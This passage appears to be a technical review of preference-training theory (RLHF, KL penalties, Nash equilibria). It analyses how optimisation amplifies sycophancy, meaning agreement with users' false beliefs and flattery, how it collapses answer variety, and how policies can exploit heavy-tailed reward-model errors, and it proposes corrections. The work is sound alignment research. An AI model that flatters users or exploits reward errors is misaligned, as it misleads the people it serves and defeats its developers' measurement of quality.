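If one answer beats every other by a majority, the original equilibrium gives that answer every time. If no answer does and there are no ties, it mixes at least three answers, as Liu and colleagues prove. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general property, Smith consistency, which means using only answers from the Smith set. This set is the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. The original equilibrium is Smith consistent.

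If every answer that agrees with the user beats every answer that corrects the user, even with only 51 per cent of annotators choosing agreement each time, the Smith set contains only agreeing answers, and the equilibrium policy gives an agreeing answer 100 per cent of the time. The same is true when the equilibrium is mixed. If three flattering answers beat one another in a cycle and all of them beat every frank answer, the policy randomises among the three flattering answers and never gives a frank one.

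The regularised equilibrium moves in the same direction but less far. At β = 0.1, a 55 per cent preference for agreement raises the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 62 per cent, the same rise that the preference for long answers produced with a fixed reference. At β = 0.01 the share reaches 99.3 per cent. An algorithm that converges faster reaches this result sooner. Tiapkin and colleagues list reinforcing annotator biases among the risks of their method.

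Shi, Liu and colleagues show that a majority winner remains the equilibrium under any distortion of the preferences that keeps each majority on the same side. They present this as robustness to errors in the preference model, but a small bias can reverse a majority when opinion is almost evenly split. If 51 per cent of careful annotators favour correction but the learned model estimates 49 per cent, the equilibrium switches from always correcting to always agreeing. Shi, Liu and colleagues also prove that no smooth transformation of the win rates can guarantee an equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution, such as a 60–40 split of opinion.

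In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, a bias towards longer answers grew over three rounds of the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, a method designed to seek an equilibrium. GPT-4o rated the answers and later judged the models. Length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent for Mistral 7B. Average answers grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral, although the rating instructions included conciseness. The practical version trains with a DPO loss on selected pairs, and the convergence guarantee doesn't cover it, so the lengthening could come from the ratings, the loss or the choice of pairs.

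## Distortions present in the optimum itself

Even when training converges to π_β, the resulting model can misrepresent the annotators' preferences. It can almost always give a response that only a modest majority prefers, or keep a behavior that most annotators dislike. If the reward model occasionally makes very large errors, a policy can also get a high reward without giving better answers.

### Preference collapse

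Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula for π_β gives the odds of the popular answer after training:

odds under π_β = odds under π_ref · (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the popular answer when these are the only two answers.

| KL weight | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 80% | Reference gives it 20% |
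|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

The optimum reproduces the annotators' split only when the reference is even and β = 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the mismatch in other cases an algorithmic bias, because it remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, a minority preference practically disappears. With an even reference and β = 0.1, an answer preferred by just over 61 per cent of annotators gets a 99 per cent share.

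A reference policy that strongly favours one answer can override even a large majority of annotators. If it gives one answer 99 per cent of the time and nine in ten annotators prefer the other, the optimum at β = 1 still gives the unpopular answer 92 per cent of the time. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the reference's influence. Stopping training early can reduce the bias, but it doesn't change the optimum.

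Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference policy very often made one answer in a pair far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens and shrinks roughly exponentially as the answer gets longer. However, this measurement compares exact texts, so extreme odds between two answers don't show that the model rarely expresses the opinion in the less likely one. For example, a model could recommend tea half the time in thousands of different wordings, each far less likely than a short recommendation of coffee.

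### Matching the annotators' split

Xiao and colleagues look for a regulariser whose optimum reproduces the preferences in the reward, meaning that π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). They replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R of the answer's probability and maximise

Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))]

At the maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must have the same value for every answer, because otherwise moving probability between answers would raise the total. Under the desired policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

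R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same total for every policy, so they don't affect the optimum. The remaining term is −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy. The preference-matching regulariser is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, or equivalently a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other form achieves preference matching, assuming that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum.

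A uniform reference no longer favours fluent text. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 sensible answers with a reward of 5 and a billion nonsensical ones with a reward of −5. Matching makes each sensible answer about 22,000 times as likely as each nonsensical one, but the nonsensical answers together still receive 98 per cent of the probability. The same problem appeared in the experiments, where OPT-1.3B trained with the plain regulariser had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is and is usually low for natural text.

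Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus where the reference probability is at least a threshold α and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They prove that the optimum matches the preferences implied by the reward among answers above the threshold. They used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 in their experiments. Almost no complete answer has a probability that high, so they presumably applied the rule to single tokens, which the theorem doesn't directly cover.

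To measure matching, they sampled two answers to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's preference for one over the other and the reward model's. These are the settings behind their headline results:

| Model and method | Matching divergence | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard (β = 1) | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
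| Llama-2-7B, conditional (α = 0.3) | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard (β = 0.1) | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional (α = 0.5) | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT, but the answers became more than twice as long. The entropy bonus probably contributed to this new bias, since −log π adds up over tokens and longer answers therefore tend to receive a larger bonus. Entropy also fell, although the regulariser is meant to raise it. The reported values are probably averages per token, given how small they are, in which case the total entropy of the longer answers still increased. The experiments compared the policies with a reward model and didn't test whether the policies represented people's opinions more fairly.

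### When matching is the right goal

Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Their example is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A model that stands in for the customers has to distinguish a 90–10 preference from a 20–80 one, and a policy that always names the favourite would hide the size of the majority. Matching is harmful for factual questions because, if 60 per cent of annotators choose the correct answer, a matching policy gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time.

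Matching also does not maximize the chance that a user gets the answer they prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of users want one answer and 40 per cent want the other, and the model can't tell which user it is serving. A policy that matches these proportions gives a user the preferred answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent. Always giving the majority's answer raises this to 60 per cent, but fails the same 40 per cent of users every time. The argument for matching is that it represents this minority, not that it improves average satisfaction.

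A 60–40 split can come from two groups with firm, opposite tastes or from a single group that finds the answers hard to tell apart. The Bradley–Terry reward is the same in both cases, but only the divided population contains a minority view to protect.

### Concentration with either direction of the KL penalty

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same odds formula to study whether the optimum makes all high-reward answers likely. They find that common settings prevent this in two ways.

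When the KL penalty is weak, small differences in reward produce very large differences in probability at the optimum. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Ordinary noise in a learned reward could easily produce a reward difference of 0.1.

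The other is unequal reference probabilities among answers with equal rewards. This is common in training on problems with checkable answers, where every correct answer scores 1. The odds between two correct answers then stay at their reference value whatever β is. For example, if a model gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, training that eliminates wrong answers raises the shares to 94 and 6 per cent. "Collapse" is a strong word for this case, because the optimum preserves the existing imbalance among correct answers without worsening it.

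When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, two answers are equally likely at exactly one KL weight:

β = (r₂ − r₁)/(log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

In one simulation, two answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so the formula gives a switch at β ≈ 0.13. As expected, the optimum favoured the likelier answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10. Tuning β can balance one such pair, but generally not many answers at once.

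Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by exchanging the policies in the penalty, which then becomes KL(π_ref ‖ π). The usual reasoning is that this "forward" divergence spreads probability over everything the target covers, while the standard "reverse" one picks out a single peak. That is true when the fitted distribution is too simple, such as one bell curve fitted to two humps. A language model is flexible enough to fit both humps under either divergence, so what matters is the shape of the target. With the exchanged penalty, the optimum is

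π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This assumes that the reference gives some probability to an answer with the highest reward. If a better answer exists that the reference never gives, the exchanged penalty can move probability to it, which the standard penalty cannot do.

The formula again leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers at their reference value. With unequal rewards, the target still concentrates on the better answer, but much less strongly. In the example with a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better answer becomes about 200 times as likely as the other if these are the only two answers. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that, under common settings, both directions tend to concentrate the target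 on a single high-reward region. The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction.

### Rescaling the reward to keep variety

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every answer that scores at least a threshold τ. Among these answers, it picks the one that the reference makes most likely, the anchor z, and sets

new reward of y = r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

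Putting this into the formula for π_β cancels π_ref(y), so all answers above the threshold become equally likely. In the example where the correct answers have probabilities of 30 and 2 per cent, the rarer one's reward rises by 0.27 at β = 0.1. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In practice, the algorithm chooses the anchor from each sampled batch.

In a small experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was prompted to pick 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either number. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving a single number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often, and correctness was similar.

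The results on open-ended prompts were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after training with the standard algorithm they modified, 4.14 with MARA and the usual penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and the exchanged penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the rise to 4.62 is clearly larger than the noise. The variety of meanings, measured with text embeddings, fell under every method, from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193. On two molecule-design tasks, MARA found roughly 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established method.

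MARA equalises the probabilities of texts, which may not equalise the probabilities of the ideas they express. If ten acceptable wordings express one idea and only one expresses another, equal probabilities for all eleven give the first idea a 91 per cent share and the second 9 per cent. Preference matching has the same problem.

### Whether maximising expected reward is enough to cause collapse

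The optimum doesn't fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. It keeps the reference odds between equally rewarded answers, but most runs stopped producing one of the numbers. Most of these runs gave only 1, the likelier number under the starting model, but others gave only 2, which moved them away from the optimum.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Without a penalty, the exact gradient for a softmax policy changes the log odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

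p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If both outcomes are equally good and better than average, the likelier one gains faster, and its lead grows.

Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 20 and 10 per cent and a wrong one with 70 per cent, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, the odds between the correct answers have risen from 2 to about 14. In this example the odds keep growing without limit, but eventually only like the square root of training time, because the advantage shrinks along with the wrong answer's probability. Sinha and colleagues instead describe the growth as exponential.

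The theorem describes how the model changes during training, although Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective. Without a penalty, every split between the two correct answers earns the same expected reward, so the objective doesn't require collapse. With a KL penalty, the optimum has odds of 2 to 1 between them, and exact training must eventually restore those odds. In this example, the recovery takes on the order of 100 units of time at β = 0.1 and 10,000 at β = 0.001, whereas the probability of the wrong answer falls to 1 per cent after about 60. A model trained with a weak penalty for a practical length of time can therefore be much less varied than the optimum. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties also add terms to the gradient that Sinha and colleagues' equation leaves out, though they say it holds regardless of either.

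Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current frequency of the outcome, which cancels the factor p. The policy then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. They tested it with Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions, and measured the share of valid solutions that the trained model found:

| Task | Standard GRPO | With inverse scaling |
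|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The molecule results are harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 high-scoring molecules with inverse scaling and 1 with the baseline, REINVENT. In their tests, REINVENT failed to find 100 such molecules within 5,000 evaluations, but in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests on a task of the same name, it needed only about 1,400. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from how Sinha and colleagues set up the baseline.

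Inverse scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its frequency, suits puzzles better than preference training. A learned Bradley–Terry reward is fixed only up to an added constant, and that constant changes the share of responses each answer receives. Rewards of 1 and 2 lead to shares of 33 and 67 per cent, but adding 10 to both rewards changes the shares to 48 and 52 per cent. Free text also rarely repeats exactly, so nearly all sampled answers have the same frequency unless developers first group them by meaning.

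### Reward errors with heavy tails

Methods that let the policy move further from the reference depend more on the accuracy of the reward. MARA, for example, raises the probability of rare texts that score well, including those that the reward model overrates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the ordinary KL penalty protects against such errors. It writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true quality and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

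Their central theorem is that if a reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for every target M and every ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. They construct this policy by raising the total probability of answers that score above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

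Suppose the probability that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Answers with rewards above a million then have a total probability of 10^(−18). Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds 150 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.003. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, adding 150 to the average would require a KL divergence of at least about 145.

Average quality barely changes because 9,999 answers in 10,000 come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's level as the divergence goes to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A heavy upper tail also makes the constant Z in the formula for π_β infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum for training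 to converge to.

Real models limit the length of their answers and so have a finite number of possible answers, which means their rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem is still relevant if the rewards look heavy-tailed up to very high values. It proves that bad policies exist but not that training finds them. An algorithm that samples its own answers would practically never draw an answer with a probability of 10^(−18).

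A companion theorem gives conditions under which the penalty works. If error and quality are independent and both have light enough tails, exp(U/β) splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error, so the error doesn't affect which levels of quality the optimum favours. Average quality then grows without limit as β falls, provided quality has no upper bound.

That guarantee requires the error to be independent of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Both tails are light, but nearly all of the highest-scoring answers are mediocre with a large error. Selecting ever higher scores therefore can't raise average quality above 1 in the limit. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why quality eventually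 fell as optimisation continued in earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

To look for heavy tails, they tested two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for random token sequences were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's for 16,000 texts from Llama-2-7B-chat. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for sequences that Starling overrated, but found none that would allow a catastrophic policy with a small KL divergence. Using the best of these sequences in 1 per cent of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.

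Kwa and colleagues conclude that both models are consistent with light-tailed error. The evidence is limited because a few tens of thousands of samples reveal little about events as rare as those in the theorem, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A bounded reward, such as the win rate in IPO, would rule out unlimited gains, but it can misrepresent the goal where extreme outcomes matter, as in their example of a trading agent that ignores very large losses.

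### Magnification of existing leanings

These results predict that a weak penalty concentrates the optimum on the highest-scoring answers, and that the reference policy determines the balance among answers with equal scores. They don't predict what the highest-scoring answers will contain. The heavy-tailed theorem doesn't predict content either, since the overrated answers could be flattering, very long or meaningless.

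How often the optimum uses typical phrasing depends heavily on the reward. Suppose the reference policy uses a typical phrasing 70 per cent of the time and an unusual one 30 per cent. If annotators are indifferent, the optimum keeps those shares at every β. If 52 per cent of them favour the typical phrasing, its share rises to 84 per cent at β = 0.1, and further rounds with a moving reference would raise it again. If 52 per cent favour the unusual phrasing instead, the typical one's share falls to 51 per cent at the same β, making the model's phrasing more varied than it was before training.

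## Theorems that predict the direction of change

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how much a trait such as agreement changes at the optimum, and they trace the sign of the change to the annotators' comparisons. The formula holds for any bounded trait.

### The covariance identity

Fix a prompt and let g(y) be the trait. The optimum gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(ηr(y))/Z, where η = 1/β and Z is the average of exp(ηr) over the reference policy's answers. The average of the trait at the optimum is therefore

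E_β[g] = E_ref[g · exp(ηr)] / Z

Subtracting the reference average gives

E_β[g] − E_ref[g] = (E_ref[g · exp(ηr)] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[exp(ηr)]) / Z

The numerator is the definition of a covariance, so

E_β[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(ηr)) / Z

Since Z is positive, the trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponentiated reward across the reference policy's answers. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, where only C agrees with the user and β = 1, the covariance is 0.92 and Z is 2.79, so agreement rises by 0.92/2.79 = 0.33, from 0.20 to 0.53.

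For a yes-or-no trait, let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that have it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(ηr) among those answers and m₀ the average among the rest. The formula becomes

change in share = p(1−p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

This is the same as multiplying the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀.

Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1−p) that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically immune, because it almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with. That is true under weak pressure, but m₁/m₀ can grow exponentially with η. In the earlier example of correcting a false premise, a reward lead of 1 at β = 0.1 raised a share of 1 per cent to 99.6 per cent, and the same lead would do the same for agreement. Agreement would stay rare only if it started at a rate as low as one in a million, which would rise to about 2 per cent.

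A model's overall rate of agreeing with false beliefs changes by the average of the changes on each prompt. The rate can therefore stay the same even if the model agrees more with some false beliefs and less with others.

### Weak pressure and the reward tilt

When η is small, exp(ηr) is approximately 1 + ηr and Z is approximately 1. The change in the trait is then about η · Cov_ref(g, r), which for a yes-or-no trait equals

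η · p(1−p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance is positive on average over the prompts, the trait becomes more common at every η up to some positive limit, which the theorem doesn't give. The approximation holds only when reward differences are small compared with β, and at β = 0.1 even a 52.5 per cent preference corresponds to a difference as large as β. Common settings are therefore often outside the range where the sign of the tilt is sure to match the sign of the change.

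*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves the same covariance identity with the true reward as the trait, so one formula describes changes in both quality and agreement. Both can rise together, so better answers on average are not evidence that the model has become less sycophantic. For example, suppose the true reward has a variance of 1, half of the reference policy's answers agree with a false belief, and agreement lowers the true reward by 0.4 on average. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus a bonus of 0.6 for agreement, then for small η the true reward rises by about 0.94η and the share of agreeing answers rises by about 0.05η.

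### A tilt that points the wrong way

Suppose 40 per cent of the reference policy's answers agree with a false belief. Nine in ten of these earn a reward of 0 and the rest earn 5, while every correcting answer earns 1. Agreeing answers average 0.5, so the tilt is −0.5 and predicts less agreement. The exact formula gives:

| Pressure η | KL weight β | m₁/m₀ | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
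| 0.1 | 10 | 0.96 | 39.1% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.96 | 39.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.28 | 46.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.79 | 79.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 298 | 99.5% |

The share of agreeing answers falls slightly, returns to 40 per cent at η ≈ 0.30 and then keeps rising until they dominate. A lemma in the same paper explains the reversal. As η increases, the share changes at a rate equal to the covariance of agreement and reward under the optimum for the current η, not under the reference policy. Increasing η also makes high-reward answers more common among the agreeing ones. At η ≈ 0.16, a fifth of agreeing answers earn 5, which brings their average reward to 1, the same as for corrections. Above that η, agreeing answers earn more on average than corrections, so their share grows.

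Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which a few corrections with exceptionally high scores reverse an initial rise in agreement. They plotted reward scores for three prompts and found distributions with different degrees of skew, so reversals are possible with real reward models. An audit that compares only average rewards could miss these reversals. To predict the outcome of strong optimisation, researchers need m₁ and m₀ at the β that developers will use, and both values depend on rare high scores that small samples often miss.

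### Best-of-N selection

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the reference policy writes N answers and the program returns the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. The program returns y if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score no higher, so without ties the probability of y is N · π_ref(y) · U(y)^(N−1). It follows that

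E_N[g] − E_ref[g] = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

This result describes the selection procedure exactly and doesn't require training to have converged. It depends only on how the reward ranks the answers, because rescaling the scores without reordering them leaves U unchanged.

In the example above, ties occur only between answers of the same kind, so they don't affect the rate of agreement. Under best-of-N, the rate drops from 40 per cent to 16 per cent at N = 3, compared with a low of 39 per cent under the KL penalty. The drop is larger because corrections outrank nine in ten agreeing answers, and best-of-N selects by rank, however small the lead. But larger samples are more likely to contain one of the agreeing answers that earn 5, so agreement is back above 40 per cent at N = 13 and reaches 73 per cent at N = 32.

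For best-of-N with N = 2, agreement increases if and only if a random agreeing answer outscores a random correcting one more than half the time. The average size of the reward gap does not affect whether agreement increases. Best-of-N and KL-regularised training can therefore move the same model in opposite directions with the same reward.

### The same identity in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists use an identity of this form, the Price equation, to describe how the average of a trait z changes between generations. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

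change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E[w · Δz]

where w is the relative fitness of each parent, meaning its contribution to the next generation divided by its share of the current one, and Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. In preference training, the answers take the place of the parents, and w is the ratio π_β/π_ref, or exp(ηr)/Z. Training changes how often the model gives an answer but not the traits of that answer, so Δz is zero and only the covariance remains. Gardner also writes the covariance as a regression slope multiplied by the variance of the trait. For a yes-or-no trait under weak pressure, the slope is η times the reward tilt and the variance is p(1−p).

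The parallel extends to learning in general. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, derives Bayesian updating as a special case of the equation, which fits reading RLHF as an update from the reference policy. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the framework to gradient descent and the Adam optimiser.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and makes no prediction by itself, since any change in frequencies satisfies it. In preference training, likewise, the change in a trait g equals Cov_ref(g, π/π_ref) for any trained policy π that gives only answers the reference policy can give, even if the training went badly wrong. Shapira and colleagues' theorem can predict the change only because this ratio has a known formula at the optimum.

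Biologists have also noted that the covariance in one generation doesn't determine the covariance in the next, a limitation that *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* calls "dynamical insufficiency". The reversal in the example is a case of this. Researchers would have to measure the covariance again on the new model's answers after each round of training.

### From comparisons to the tilt

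Shapira and colleagues next ask which comparisons make the tilt positive. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, directly compare the two groups. For these pairs, they define the bias statistic

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. The average runs over agreeing and correcting answers that the reference policy would give.

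If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted difference in reward for each pair equals the log odds of the preference. Averaging over mixed pairs then shows that the reward tilt equals B. A positive B means that annotators favour the user's stated position, whatever it is. B can be positive for both of two prompts that take opposite sides of the same issue, so collecting prompts from both sides doesn't remove the tilt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states that raters share when they label, which cause systematic rather than random errors.

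B averages log odds, so it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the rest win only 1 per cent. Annotators then prefer agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs. But the log odds are 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, so B is −0.09 and the learned reward favours correction on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when agreement wins almost every comparison.

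In practice, a negative tilt of this kind offers little protection. Terrible answers lower the average reward, but the optimal policy stops producing them. In the example, agreement declines only for η below about 0.1 (β above about 10). If the reference policy agrees half the time, agreement rises to 57 per cent at β = 1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.1.

A majority preference for agreement can also fail to predict the outcome under stronger optimization pressure when the highest-reward answers are corrections. Suppose all agreeing answers have reward 0, four fifths of corrections have reward −1 and the rest have reward 2. Annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 61 per cent of mixed pairs and the tilt is +0.4, but fine-tuning at β = 1 reduces agreement from 50 to 36 per cent.

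If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, B and the tilt can have opposite signs. The paper gives an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. Annotators prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent. No reward can represent this cycle. B is 0.32, mostly because annotators almost always prefer b to d, but the best-fitting reward has a tilt of −0.066.

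A further theorem limits the discrepancy. If the true and fitted win probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average, then

tilt ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the tilt must be positive once B exceeds 0.22, which corresponds to a uniform preference of about 56 per cent for agreement. If some comparisons are as lopsided as 99 to 1, the threshold rises to 2.02, or about 88 per cent. The guarantee is therefore weak when annotators are nearly unanimous about some pairs.

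Researchers also can't calculate B directly from datasets with one label per pair, because a single label makes the preference look unanimous, and the log odds of a unanimous preference are infinite. They need either many labels for each pair or a model that pools information across pairs, and such a model adds its own assumptions.

### The smallest correction that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues also derive a change to the reward that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. Among policies that agree with false beliefs in prompts no more often than the reference policy does, they choose the one closest to the ordinary optimum π_β, measured by KL(π ‖ π_β). This policy also gives up the least value, by the identity linking objective value to KL divergence.

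The solution is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λA, where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 otherwise, and

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−ηλ). This value of λ makes the two averages equal, so the odds of agreement don't change. If training would reduce agreement without this penalty, λ is zero and the reward stays the same.

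In the example with rare rewards of 5, the penalty is 0 at η = 0.2, 1.76 at η = 1 and 2.85 at η = 2. As the pressure grows, the penalty approaches 4, the gap between the best agreeing answer and the best correcting answer. A developer who lowers β therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

The correction keeps the rate of agreement constant, but the kind of agreement can still change. At η = 1, the answers that earn a reward of 5 grow from 10 to 94 per cent of all agreeing answers, with or without the penalty. If those are the flattering answers, they rise from 4 to 38 per cent of the total while agreement stays at exactly 40 per cent. The theorem covers any trait, but developers can penalise only the traits they thought to measure. The correction also doesn't remove any sycophancy already present in the reference policy.

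A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of compute and might not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore proposes a single λ for all prompts with a false belief. This keeps only the average rate of agreement from rising, so agreement can still increase on some of those prompts if it decreases on others.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a penalty of this form. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They had OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems and selected the piece with the highest reward for each poem. They measured sycophancy by how much more often feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than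 when the user claimed to dislike it. As the number of candidates increased, this gap grew under the original reward and shrank under the penalised reward.

Shapira and colleagues cite this as empirical support for a global penalty. It supports subtracting an agreement signal but doesn't test the formula for λ, because Papadatos and Freedman chose the multiple of the signal to subtract so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward, and because poems don't involve a belief that is true or false.

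### The need for a reliable agreement detector

The correction depends on a program that detects agreement during training. The program must also identify which prompts contain a false belief. Otherwise, the penalty would discourage the model from confirming true beliefs.

Language models that act as judges match people fairly well. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three annotators on 81.5 per cent of 300 answers, while pairs of annotators agreed 75.2 per cent of the time. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first uses reference information on whether the user's claim is valid, and it matched human labels on about 92 per cent of 299 answers. Probes are less accurate. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports accuracy of around 80 per cent for a probe on sparse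 features extracted from the network and 60 per cent for one on its raw activations.

A judge's errors can also be systematic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared a judge with four annotators on 38 complete answers in a sycophancy benchmark. When the judge disagreed with the majority, it almost always rejected an answer that the annotators considered correct. A penalty based on such a judge would also discourage some accurate answers.

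Even a small detection error rate can make the penalty fail when optimisation is strong. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with a false belief, agreeing with it earns 1 more than correcting it, and the detector misses 8 per cent of agreeing answers. A penalty of 1 on detected answers works tolerably at β = 1, where it reduces the share of answers that agree from 73 to 53 per cent. At β = 0.1, more than 99.9 per cent of answers agree despite the penalty, nearly all in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn of this risk and note that agreement is often implicit, as when an answer presents only the evidence that favours the user.

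### Experiments on the tilt

To find out how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the SycophancyEval benchmark. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's earlier answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three open reward models, which have about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons.

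On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar across source datasets and reward models, and the larger models did no better than the smallest. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward slightly more often after direct challenges than after tentative suggestions.

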